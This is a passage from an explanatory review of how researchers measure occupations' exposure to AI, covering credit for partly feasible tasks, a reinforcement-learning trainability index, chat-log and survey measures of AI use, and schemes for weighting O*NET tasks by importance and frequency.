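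| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 labels | 2026, evidence, plain average | 2026, evidence, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (E1 only) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 (full credit) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, increasing the credit given to uncertain tasks raises the number of exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% of employment to 57%. The newer ratings put fewer tasks in the uncertain group, so they are less sensitive to the credit, but the calibrated count still grows fivefold. The calibrated index gives more exposed workers than the 2023 labels when the credit is 0.25 or less and fewer when it is 0.5 or more, so whether the new method raises or lowers measured exposure depends on the credit chosen.

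Part of this swing comes from counting workers above a cutoff. Suppose workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on E1 tasks and 50% on E2 tasks. The occupation's exposure is 0.45 if E2 tasks get half credit and 0.575 if they get a credit of 0.75, so all its workers move from "not exposed" to "exposed" at once. Average exposure, weighted by employment, changes more smoothly. With the 2023 labels, it rises from 0.146 with no credit to 0.557 with full credit, a factor of about four instead of thirteen.

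Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit E2 tasks should get, because the credit expresses how much an unrealized possibility should count today. Evidence about AI can show that a task belongs in E2. If a company then builds the missing software, the task moves to E1, but that does not show what its score should have been the year before. A training agency planning for next year might reasonably give E2 tasks no credit, while a government thinking about the next 20 years might give them full credit.

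One could try to make the question empirical by setting the credit equal to the probability that someone builds the software within, say, five years, which data could help forecast. But someone would still have to choose the five years and decide that a likely speed-up should count in proportion to its probability, and they would have to decide what the measure is for before making those choices.

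Mouchel and colleagues' index and the 2023 labels differ partly in their judgments of what AI can do, although Mouchel and colleagues say that this is not the largest difference. Even at full credit, where every E2 task counts as exposed, the two sets of labels give totals of 74.1 million and 48.7 million. Of the tasks that GPT-4 put in E2 in 2023, the calibrated scores move 18% up to E1 and 41% down to E0, such as construction managers' inspections of projects for compliance with building codes. A move to E0 means that even purpose-built software could not halve the time. The credit given to E2 tasks is a choice, but this is a factual claim that better evidence could confirm or refute.

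The credit also affects which occupations rank highest. At half credit or more, the calibrated index and the 2023 labels rank occupations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. With no credit, the correlation drops to 0.54. Publishing results for several credits, as Eloundou and colleagues did with their three measures, takes little extra work and lets readers pick the figure that suits their purpose.

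### What reinforcement learning could teach a model

Every score so far depends on a judgment of what AI systems can do now or could do with added software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask instead which tasks AI could learn. Their index concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good results. Developers rely on it heavily to improve models after their initial training. It works best where a model can practice in software and a person or program can tell good attempts from bad ones.

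The index covers 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations, and a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the rating. It first decided whether a task requires a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of tasks. It rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight questions:

- How objectively can someone verify the result?
- How cheaply can software simulate the setting?
- Is the necessary information available in digital form?
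- How much do cases vary, and how broad is the knowledge they require?
- How many decisions depend on earlier ones?
- How quick and specific is the feedback?
- Can a program operate the tools?
- Does the work produce something that a grader can inspect separately?

High ratings always mean that training is easier, so a task with very varied cases gets a low rating on the fourth question. The average of the eight ratings, S, then becomes a score from 0 to 100:

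score = (S − 1)/9 × 100

A task that averages 5.5 scores 50. The prompt includes instructions to consider methods available now or plausible within five years, and to take the occupation into account. The same task description can therefore get different scores in different occupations. For example, drafting letters is routine for a legal secretary but can involve high-level strategy for a chief executive.

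Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations score zero. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. That is much closer agreement than Yin, Vu and Persico found with the 2023 rubric, although some of it comes from the models' shared zeros for physical tasks. GLM-5.3 still gave a higher average score across occupations than Gemini, 33.1 compared with 29.0.

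The new index and the β scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023 agree much less on office work than on physical work. Their correlation across occupations is 0.912, mostly because both score physical work low. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that can be done digitally, the correlation fell to 0.379. With the human raters' β scores it was slightly negative, at −0.102.

The 2023 scores and the new index differ on work that a chatbot can speed up but that is hard to grade. Musicians, chief executives, editors and biochemists rank lower on the new index. A model may save editors and writers hours of drafting, but no program can reliably tell which of two essays is better. Microbiologists and other laboratory scientists also rank lower on the new index, partly because their hands-on work scores zero.

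Air traffic controllers, power plant operators and railroad conductors show the opposite pattern. They work with little text, so a language model seemed of limited use to them in 2023. But they monitor and control systems whose instruments report results immediately, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that this makes their work suitable for training AI. A high score does not mean that regulators would let a machine take over, or that the savings would cover the fixed cost of building a training environment. The researchers leave both questions open and have not yet compared the index with actual automation.

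Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimate that the two indices disagree on 8.2 million US positions. The 2023 labels would miss only about three million of these, the ones with low 2023 scores and high scores for reinforcement learning. The other five million or so are in occupations that score high on the 2023 labels and low on the new index, so the paper overstates the gap when it describes all 8.2 million as missed by existing measures. The three million make up 3.3% of the 93.7 million positions in the data and pay about $75,800 a year on average, compared with $93,800 across all positions.

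## Scoring tasks by how people use AI

A rater who scores a task has to judge what AI could do with it. Scores can instead be based on how people use AI. Companies that run chatbots can match their users' conversations to O*NET tasks, and survey researchers can ask workers what they use AI for. But each company's chat logs cover only its own customers and seldom include their occupations, and workers can report only the AI use they notice.

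### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task. For the first edition, Anthropic used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to match about a million conversations to O*NET tasks. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used later index data, from August and November 2025, to calculate a score they call observed exposure. They counted work-related conversations on Claude's website and requests through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

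Mouchel and colleagues write the score for one task as a product:

score = U × F × A

- U is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related observations, and 0 if it has fewer.
- F is 1 if the task's 2023 score from Eloundou and colleagues is at least 0.5, which means that it is in E1 or E2. Otherwise F is 0.
- A lies between 0.5 and 1. It is 1 if Claude does the task for people and 0.5 if Claude only assists them.

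If half of a task's recorded use is automated, the task scores about 0.75. It gets that score whether it has 100 observations or 100,000, so observed exposure shows that people use Claude for a task but not how much they use it.

Mouchel and colleagues report that 100 observations are about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies roughly four million observations in total. Most tasks still score zero, because people use Claude heavily for a few tasks and rarely for the rest. If the observations were spread evenly over O*NET's list, every task would have more than 200 and pass the 100-observation minimum. When several O*NET statements describe nearly the same activity, Massenkoff and McCrory split the conversations among them to avoid double counting. If they split the counts before applying the minimum, 400 conversations divided among five similar statements would leave 80 for each, and all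 five tasks would score zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory calculate each occupation's score by averaging its task scores, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of the share of working time it takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Observed exposure is 33% in computer and mathematical occupations, where AI could speed up 94% of the work based on the 2023 scores.

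Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap as a sign that use is far behind what AI could do, but part of it comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always as an assistant, observed exposure would still be only 50%. They tried varying choices such as the minimum number of observations and the extra weight given to automated use. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, which is good evidence for the ranking but not for the percentages.

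### How the 2023 scores enter the measure

Because of F, a task that GPT-4 labeled E0 in 2023 has an observed exposure of zero, even if thousands of people use Claude for it every day. The filter is plausibly meant to exclude questions about work that people do by hand. A homeowner's question about a leaking tap, for example, should not make plumbers count as exposed. But the filter also removes any real use that GPT-4 failed to anticipate.

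Comparisons between observed exposure and the 2023 scores are therefore partly circular. Mouchel and colleagues measured how well the 2023 scores separate tasks with positive observed exposure from tasks without it, using the same scale as for physical tasks, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The 2023 scores reached 0.766 over all 3,391 tasks in the test, but only 0.543 among the 1,863 tasks that pass the filter. Most of the apparent success came from E0 tasks, which could not have a positive value however people used AI. Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings reached between 0.642 and 0.670 on the tasks that pass.

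Data without the filter do support the 2023 scores. Across four editions of the Economic Index, Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible, and 68% on tasks in E1. GPT-4 had rated only about 55% of tasks as feasible and 13.5% as E1, so use is concentrated where one would expect from the rubric.

The filter thus discards only about 3% of use, but this could still matter because the measure counts tasks, not conversations. Three percent of four million observations is 120,000, which, if spread evenly, could bring 1,200 more tasks up to the minimum of 100. Mouchel and colleagues' data contain 1,288 tasks with a positive score, so the number could almost double. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the discarded use is unlikely to be spread that evenly.

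The filter will probably cause a bigger problem over time. Massenkoff and McCrory want to track how the gap between capability and use narrows, but the filter limits measured use to tasks that looked feasible for the models of early 2023. If people start using newer systems for other tasks, that use will not raise observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the 2023 scores.

### Microsoft's applicability score

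In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a measure from chat logs without this filter. They used about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were chosen at random, and half were conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. They matched the conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities instead of its tasks. Because occupations share these activities, the researchers did not have to guess which occupation a conversation belonged to.

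They classified each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to accomplish and once for what the chatbot did. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem and the chatbot's action is to advise on technology. GPT-4o summarized the conversation, a program ranked the 332 activities by their similarity to the summary, and GPT-4o then decided whether each one matched. On average, a conversation matched about three user goals and six chatbot actions. Even human annotators often disagreed about which activities a conversation involved. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with one another at about 0.51 and with GPT-4o at about 0.40.

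The score for an occupation is

a = w₁k₁c₁p₁ + w₂k₂c₂p₂ + …

with one term for each activity in the occupation:

- w is the activity's weight.
- k (coverage) is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise.
- c (completion) is the share of its conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task, as judged by a smaller model, GPT-4o mini.
- p (scope) is the share of its conversations in which the chatbot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

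Suppose an occupation has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Copilot use covers the two larger ones, with completion rates of 0.8 and 0.9 and scope shares of 0.5 and 0.6. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.36, although covered activities make up 80% of the job. The score is therefore not the percentage of work that is exposed. The researchers calculate one score from user goals and another from chatbot actions, and average them. For chatbot actions, they leave out the weight of physical tasks because a chatbot can't do those itself.

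Tomlinson and colleagues weight each task by 2 to the power of its O*NET importance rating, multiplied by its relevance rating. A task with an importance of 4 and a relevance of 90% gets 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, and one with an importance of 3 and a relevance of 60% gets 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, a third as much. They add up the task weights within each activity and divide by the occupation's total. They don't use frequency in the score, only to estimate how often the whole workforce does each activity.

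Media and communication workers have the highest average of any occupational group, at 0.38, and home health aides and nursing assistants are near the bottom, at 0.04. Coverage affects the ranking most, but completion and scope matter a great deal for a few occupations. Graphic designers would be in the top 3% on coverage alone, but they rank in the middle because Copilot did badly at visual design in 2024.

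Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% cutoff to minimize the number of occupations with none or all of their activities covered. Other reasonable cutoffs barely change the ranking of occupations, but they greatly change how much work counts as covered. Almost no US workers have half of their importance-weighted work covered if an activity needs 1% of use to count, while almost all do if it needs 0.01%. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore recommend their scores only for comparing occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its own AI exposure categories. Sensitivity to the cutoff is also an objection to Anthropic's minimum of 100 observations and to the finding that 30% of workers have no exposure.

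Across occupations, weighted by employment, the scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. This is better evidence for the rubric than its agreement with Anthropic's filtered measure, because the correlation would have been lower if people had used Copilot heavily for activities that raters thought unexposed.

### Asking workers

A count of conversations does not show how many people do the same task without AI. If users are equally active, a task done by 10 million people, 1% of whom use a chatbot for it, will produce more conversations than a task done by 50,000 specialists, 80% of whom use one. To calculate an adoption rate, researchers also need the number of people who do the task.

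Bick and colleagues got both numbers from the survey described earlier, which covered nearly 14,000 workers aged 18 to 64. Respondents typed in their job title, and software matched it to an occupation. They then picked an average of 4.7 activities from the list for that occupation. An activity's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who say generative AI regularly helps them with it. The rate was 61% for reading documents to gather technical information and zero for driving trucks. Adoption rates correlated at 0.73 to 0.76 between survey waves, so they contain much more than noise.

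By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%. No activity had a rate above 70%, so at least 30% of the workers doing any given activity did not use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with the 2023 scores based on GPT-4's labels and with the older indices. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each explains. The older indices exist only for occupations.

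| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 labels, no credit for E2 (α) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 2023 labels, half credit (β) | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| 2023 labels, full credit (ζ) | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 52.9% | |
| Webb | 22.8% | |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | |

The last index, published in 2018, falls below the range of 5% to 53% that Bick and colleagues give in their summary.

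The 2023 measures that give E2 tasks more credit predict adoption better. By 2025 and 2026 workers were using AI for many of these tasks, so the measure that gave them no credit was almost useless for predicting which occupations had adopted AI. This is evidence for giving today's E2 tasks some credit when predicting adoption a few years ahead, though it doesn't settle how much.

No score predicts an individual worker's AI use well. Occupation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in whether workers use AI, and the full-credit 2023 measure accounts for 8%. The activity a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding differences between individual workers raises this to 44%, because some people use AI for much of what they do and others for almost nothing. Age, sex, race and education explain little of these differences between people.

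The survey's respondents come from a commercial online panel that pays its members, who may be more comfortable with digital tools than most workers. Bick and colleagues weighted the sample to match official employment data, and its ChatGPT use is close to that in a survey that recruited people by random address, so the panel is probably not badly skewed. Results for single occupations are less reliable. Bick and colleagues report rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a simple random sample of 20, an adoption rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. They found that 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers use AI at work, about 41 and 28 points more than the 2023 scores predict, but some surprises like these may be noise.

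### Why chat logs disagree

The survey and the chat logs differ widely on which activities people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with published data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to how the companies match conversations to tasks.

An O*NET task usually combines an activity with the occupational purpose it serves. When a lawyer pastes in a paragraph and asks for tighter wording, the request is part of drafting a legal document, but a classifier that has only the text and not the user's occupation will probably label it as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. For the same reason, too many conversations are classified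 as designing computer systems or gathering information from sources. The ten largest activities make up 46% to 61% of all use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

As a result, occupations with generic tasks on their lists, such as editors, get credit for conversations by workers in other occupations, and those other occupations lose it. A cutoff limits the undeserved credit, because extra conversations add nothing to the coverage of a task that has already passed it. But it increases the loss for the other occupations. If a lawyer's conversations count as editing, the legal drafting task may fall short of the cutoff and score zero.

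Microsoft's measure is less vulnerable, since it assigns each conversation to every matching activity and counts it toward every occupation that shares the activity. But Copilot's users include people who aren't at work. When someone uses it to plan a holiday, its answer may count as the kind of information that tour guides give. Tour and travel guides score 0.32, among the highest of any occupation group.

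### What a zero can mean

A zero in usage data has at least four possible explanations:

- AI cannot help with the task, as with collecting blood samples.
- AI could help, but workers have not adopted it. The 2023 labels rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they found no sign of Claude doing it. Legal limits and the need for human checks can hold back use of this kind.
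- Workers use a different AI product for the task.
- People use the platform for the task, but the classifier files their conversations elsewhere or there are too few to reach the cutoff.

Only the first means that the task is not exposed, and legal work shows the risk of assuming it. Legal support workers, including paralegals, score 0.06 on Microsoft's measure, the same as construction helpers. Yet half of the workers in the survey who research laws and precedents use generative AI to do so, and Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index gives paralegals 0.86. Lawyers and paralegals often have specialized research services, whose use would not appear in the logs of a free consumer chatbot.

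The biases of the other platforms depend on who uses them. Claude's users do a lot of coding and mathematics, so its logs are weighted toward programmers and other office occupations, while ChatGPT's logs contain more writing. Copilot's data are from 2024 and reflect much weaker models than today's. Measured exposure can also grow because the users change. Between January and September 2024, the number of user goals that accounted for 75% of Copilot activity rose from 20 to 28, and the average score rose with it. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users were probably responsible, since another analysis found that individual users were using Copilot for a narrower range of things over time.

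Surveys of workers can err in the opposite direction from chat logs and understate AI use, because some of that use does not involve the worker. In the survey, 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers said they used generative AI at work, far fewer than the 61% and 56% that the 2023 scores predict. In Anthropic's data, both are among the ten most exposed occupations. The difference may arise because much of the use in Anthropic's data comes from businesses whose software calls Claude directly, which Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see in customer service. An employee whose company automates incoming questions might truthfully report not using AI. Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since workers may not recognize AI built into other software.

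Mouchel and colleagues allowed for ambiguous zeros when they fitted their index to Claude use. They gave tasks with recorded use full weight and each zero a weight of 1 minus the average score from their seven models. If the models rated an unused task at 0.8, its zero counted a fifth as much as a recorded use. This limits how much a gap in one company's data can lower the score of a task that AI can clearly do. But it also means that the models' judgments determine how much the usage data can correct those judgments, which Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge is circular.

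## Weighting tasks by importance and core status

Scores based on judgment or usage data describe single tasks. To get a figure for an occupation, researchers must also decide how much each task counts. Many base these weights on O*NET's ratings. The weights reflect how prominent a task is in a job, and researchers mostly don't claim that they measure how long it takes.

All these schemes give each task a raw weight, v, and divide it by the total for the occupation:

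wᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

The schemes differ only in their choice of v. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose O*NET's survey gave a hypothetical barber's four tasks the ratings below, and AI can help with bookings and records but not with the rest.

| Task | Relevance | Importance | Frequency | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hair | 100% | 4.8 | Hourly or more | 0 |
| Sterilize tools | 100% | 4.7 | Hourly or more | 0 |
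| Book appointments | 80% | 3.6 | Several times daily | 1 |
| Keep business records | 50% | 2.8 | More than weekly | 1 |

### Counting tasks

The simplest choice is v = 1 for every task. The occupation's figure is then the share of its listed tasks that are exposed, which is 50% for the barber. Equal weights need no survey answers, so they work for tasks and occupations that O*NET has not rated. Tomlinson and colleagues fall back on equal weights when an occupation has no ratings, but they drop unrated tasks from occupations that have some ratings.

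The drawback is that the figure depends on how finely O*NET divides the work. If its analysts had listed recording sales and recording expenses separately, three of the barber's five tasks would be exposed, and the figure would rise to 60% with no change in the job. Mouchel and colleagues object that a simple average gives the same weight to work that people do continuously and work that they do occasionally.

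Eloundou and colleagues reported results with equal weights and also with weights based on O*NET's two classes of task, where v is 1 for a core task and ½ for a supplemental one. The barber's records are supplemental because only half of barbers keep them, so the weighted share of tasks that are exposed falls to 1.5/3.5, or 43%. Schaal counts core tasks double, which gives the same result because only the ratio between the weights matters.

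Giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones has a limited effect on measured exposure. If a share p of an occupation's tasks is core, their combined weight rises from p to 2p/(1 + p). For example, when 70% of tasks are core, they get 82% of the weight. Exposure would then change by at most 12 percentage points, as it would if AI could help with every core task and no supplemental one. The largest possible change for any mix of tasks is about 17 points.

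The two classes are also coarse, since a task that barely qualifies as core gets the same weight as one that everybody does and rates 5 for importance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared core status with their estimates of working time, which combine O*NET frequencies with a language model's ranking of how long tasks take. Core tasks averaged about 23 minutes a day and supplemental tasks 15. That ratio of 1.5 to 1 makes a two-to-one weighting a tolerable guess for the average task in each class, but core status explained only 1.3% of the variation in time among 17,525 tasks. Some of that variation arises only because workers in occupations with short task lists have more time for each task, which core status could not explain. Even so, core status is a very weak predictor of how long people spend on a given task.

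Relevance can also serve as a weight. If v is the percentage of workers who do the task, the raw weights add up to the number of tasks an average worker does, and the occupation's figure is the share of those tasks that is exposed. For the barber this is 1.3/3.3, or 39%. Relevance weights give less weight to specialized tasks that few people in an occupation do, but they count a yearly task the same as an hourly one if everyone does both. Researchers have mostly used relevance together with other ratings.

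### Importance is not time

With importance weights, v is the task's average importance rating, from 1 to 5. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor used these weights in 2011, and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used them in 2018, according to the survey of earlier methods by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use them for their reinforcement-learning index, and they recalculated the 2023 exposure scores with the same weights so that differences in weighting would not be mistaken for differences in exposure. With these weights, the barber's exposure is 6.4/15.9, or 40%.

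The importance-weighted exposure score is harder to describe than a share of tasks because it has no unit such as tasks, hours or dollars. It is an average that gives more weight to the tasks workers consider important. O*NET respondents rate a task's importance "for performance of the occupation," but the questionnaire does not define importance further. Some may judge it by how much harm a mistake would do, and others by how central the task is to the job.

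Neither interpretation is about time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that barbers give high importance ratings both to cutting hair and to cleaning and sterilizing their instruments, though they surely spend much longer cutting hair. Dirty scissors can infect a customer, so sterilizing them matters even if it takes two minutes. A professor's email, by contrast, may fill much of the week yet matter little to the work.

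Importance weights can be further from time shares than equal weights are. Suppose a professor has 20 tasks, rates the importance of email 2.5, and gives the other 19 an average of 4. If email takes six hours of a 40-hour week, its time share is 15%. Equal weights give it 5%, importance weights give it 3.2%, and core weights give it 2.6% if all the other tasks are core. AI can help with email, so in this case importance and core weights both lower the professor's exposure, while time weights would raise it.

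It is unclear how common such cases are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked each occupation's tasks by importance and by estimated time. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation in 504 of 876 occupations (58%). In those occupations, nearly three-quarters of task pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with the half expected by chance. The average for all 876 would be lower because the correlation in the other occupations was too weak to detect. Importance therefore gives some information about time, but not enough to replace time estimates for a particular job.

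Using the importance ratings directly as weights also assumes that a task rated 4 counts twice as much as one rated 2. If O*NET had numbered its five answers from 0 to 4, the same two answers would be 3 and 1, and the first task would count three times as much. Tomlinson and colleagues avoid this problem by using 2 to the power of the importance rating as the weight. Numbering the answers from 0 would then halve every raw weight and leave the relative weights unchanged. But each extra point of importance now doubles a task's weight, and the survey provides no evidence for doubling it instead of tripling it.

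### Combining the ratings

Michael Webb's patent-based index uses the average of frequency, importance and relevance, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarize it:

v = (frequency + importance + relevance) / 3

The three ratings have different scales, so they need to be put on a common one before they are averaged. If each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the barber's exposure is 39%. The result is an index of general prominence and, like the importance-weighted figure, has no unit.

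Adding ratings lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. A task that only a fifth of workers do, once a year, but that they rate 5 for importance, averages (0 + 1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. A task that everyone does daily and rates 3 averages (0.67 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.72, less than twice as much. Yet the average worker does the second task about 260 times a year and the first once every five years, a ratio of 1,300 to 1.

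Multiplying ratings avoids this, because a task that is rare or that few people do gets little weight however important it is. Tomlinson and colleagues multiply their importance term by relevance, which puts the barber's exposure at 20%. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, multiply frequency by importance:

v = yearly count × importance

This product, unlike the other weights here, is meant to approximate shares of working time. Hosseini and Lichtinger use it to estimate how much time AI could save in each occupation. They average the 2023 β scores with these weights and halve the result, because the rubric's threshold is a 50% time saving. They estimate that AI could save 17% of working time in the average occupation.

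A task's share of working time depends on how many times a year workers do it, multiplied by how long it takes each time. Using importance in place of duration assumes that a task rated 4 takes twice as long each time as a task rated 2. For the barber, we count "hourly or more" as 2,080 times a year, "several times daily" as 780 and "more than weekly" as 104, and reduce the last two to allow for barbers who don't do the task. Exposure is then 11%. If cutting hair fills 85% of the day, sterilizing 7%, bookings 6% and records 2%, the correct figure is 8%, so the estimate looks good.

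The product's exposure figure for the barber is close to the share of working time exposed only because AI scores zero on both of the barber's main tasks. The product gives cutting hair 45% of the weight and sterilizing 44%, although cutting hair takes twelve times as long. If a new machine took over the sterilizing, the product would put the barber's exposure at 55%, but only 15% of the barber's working time would be exposed.

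Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, for core tasks only, frequency times importance matched their ranking of tasks by estimated time better than importance alone. The correlation was significant in 575 of 876 occupations, and in those the rankings agreed on about four-fifths of task pairs. But they report that frequency alone was mostly unrelated to estimated time. The two results are hard to reconcile, since frequency varies far more than importance and should largely determine the product. Neither is strong evidence for or against this weight.

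Hosseini and Lichtinger also have a good reason for using more than one kind of weight. They estimate the training an occupation requires by averaging the training needed for each task, using core weights rather than the product. They argue that entry to an occupation depends on whether a person can do its tasks at all, whereas time savings depend on how long the tasks take. An airline pilot may never have to land after an engine failure but should be able to before starting the job, and weighting by time would make that skill almost irrelevant to the training a pilot needs. Importance and core weights are better suited to estimating the skills and training an occupation requires than to estimating how much of a working day AI could affect.

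### Why importance weights barely change the results

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculated their index with and without importance weights. They found a correlation of 0.9995 between the two sets of scores and concluded that the weighting has minimal effect.

The main reason is that importance ratings lie in a narrow band. Core tasks have ratings between 3 and 5 by definition, so no core task can outweigh another by more than five to three. Ratings probably cluster near the top partly because only people who do a task rate it, and few workers regard their own regular duties as unimportant. The effect on an occupation's exposure follows from a short formula:

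weighted exposure − unweighted exposure = r × SD(s) × SD(I) / mean(I)

Here s is a task's exposure score, I is its importance rating, r is the correlation between the two across the occupation's tasks, and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose half of an occupation's tasks are fully exposed and have ratings of 4.4, and the other half are unexposed and have ratings of 3.6. Then r is 1, the SD of the scores is 0.5, the SD of the ratings is 0.4 and the mean rating is 4. The weights raise exposure by 1 × 0.5 × 0.4/4 = 0.05, from 50% to 55%. A weaker correlation is more realistic and would change exposure by a percentage point or two.

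The correlation of 0.9995 implies changes of about that size or smaller. The index has a standard deviation of 18.5 points across occupations, on a 100-point scale, so two versions that correlate this closely typically differ by about 0.6 points. That figure leaves out any uniform shift or stretch of all the scores, which a correlation cannot detect. Some of the agreement is automatic, because 47 occupations score zero whatever the weights.

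Importance ratings vary little among an occupation's tasks, so weighting by them barely changes the average, whether or not the ratings are accurate. If the ratings were shuffled at random among those tasks, the weighted score would still be close to the unweighted one, and the correlation across occupations would still be very high. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the choice of weights is unimportant, or that either equal weights or importance weights are close to the true time shares.

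The narrow band also keeps importance weights from matching how workers spend their time in many jobs. In an occupation with 20 core tasks, the largest possible weight for one task is 5/(5 + 19 × 3), or 8%, which requires a rating of 5 for that task and 3 for all the others. A barber who spends most of the day cutting hair exceeds that limit, as do truck drivers and court reporters. With core weights, a task in an occupation with 20 tasks can get at most 9.5%, even if the other 19 are all supplemental.

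A more demanding test would use weights that vary about as much as working time does. The earlier examples of actuaries and massage therapists show that such weights can have a large effect. Frequency is the only O*NET rating that varies on a similar scale, since a task done hourly happens about 2,000 times as often as one done yearly.

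## Turning frequency answers into task shares

O*NET's frequency answers are words, such as "daily" or "more than monthly", but a weighted average needs numbers. Bouquet and Sheffi worked out the most detailed conversion. They estimate how many times a year the average worker does each task, then divide that count by the total for all the occupation's tasks to get the task's frequency share. This equals the task's share of working time only if every task takes the same amount of time each time it is done, so they call it a proxy.

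Mouchel and colleagues weight their 2026 exposure index with these shares, so the number of workers they count as exposed depends on the conversion as well as the AI ratings.

### From answers to a yearly count

The inputs are the percentages that O*NET publishes for each task. R is the task's relevance, and F₁ to F₇ are the shares of answers in the seven frequency categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The calculation has four steps:

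1. Restore the workers who never do the task, since they skipped the frequency question. They make up 1 − R of all workers. The share of all workers in category c is then R × F꜀.
2. Convert each category into a number of occurrences a year. "Never" becomes 0, and the seven categories become 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080.
3. Multiply each number by the share of all workers in that category, and add up the results. This gives the yearly count, m.
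4. Divide the task's yearly count by the sum of the counts for all tasks in the occupation.

For task i in an occupation with n tasks,

frequency shareᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The numbers in the second step assume a year of 260 working days, or 52 weeks of five days. "Several times daily" counts as three times a day, "hourly or more" as eight, and "more than weekly" as twice a week. Most categories cover a range, and "hourly or more" has no upper limit, so a cashier who scans an item every few seconds and a nurse who checks a monitor once an hour both get 2,080 times a year.

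Because "never" counts as zero times a year, the first step has the same effect as multiplying by relevance. A daily task that only 30% of workers do then counts as 0.3 × 260 = 78 times a year instead of 260.

Bouquet and Sheffi illustrate the method with farm labor contractors, who recruit and supervise crews for growers. Their estimates follow, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | Yearly count | Frequency share |
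|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 (116) | 24.0% (5.4) |
| Employ foremen to deal directly with workers | 354 (142) | 18.1% (6.3) |
| Pay wages | 343 (168) | 17.5% (7.3) |
| Provide food, drinking water and field sanitation | 287 (51) | 14.6% (3.0) |
| Recruit and hire agricultural workers | 246 (90) | 12.6% (4.4) |
| Furnish tools | 142 (30) | 7.3% (1.7) |
| Direct and transport workers to work sites | 116 (25) | 5.9% (1.5) |

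The counts add up to about 1,960, and 471 divided by 1,960 gives supervision its 24%.

Some of the counts look odd. The average contractor apparently pays wages 343 times a year, more than once every working day. A minority of respondents can produce an average that high. If a sixth answered "hourly or more" and the rest never paid anyone, the average would still be 347. Some respondents may also have counted each worker's pay separately, while others counted each payday once.

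### One set of answers, two sets of weights

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a worked example in 2022 that shows how much the top category matters. It was studying how much time people spend on "green" tasks, such as those that cut pollution or save energy, and used O*NET for its detailed task lists. In the example, 80% of workers do the task, and 10% of those, or 8% of all workers, do it hourly or more. The table applies Bouquet and Sheffi's numbers to these answers.

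| How often | Workers who do the task | All workers | Times a year | Added to the yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 5% | 4% | 1 | 0.04 |
| More than yearly | 10% | 8% | 4 | 0.32 |
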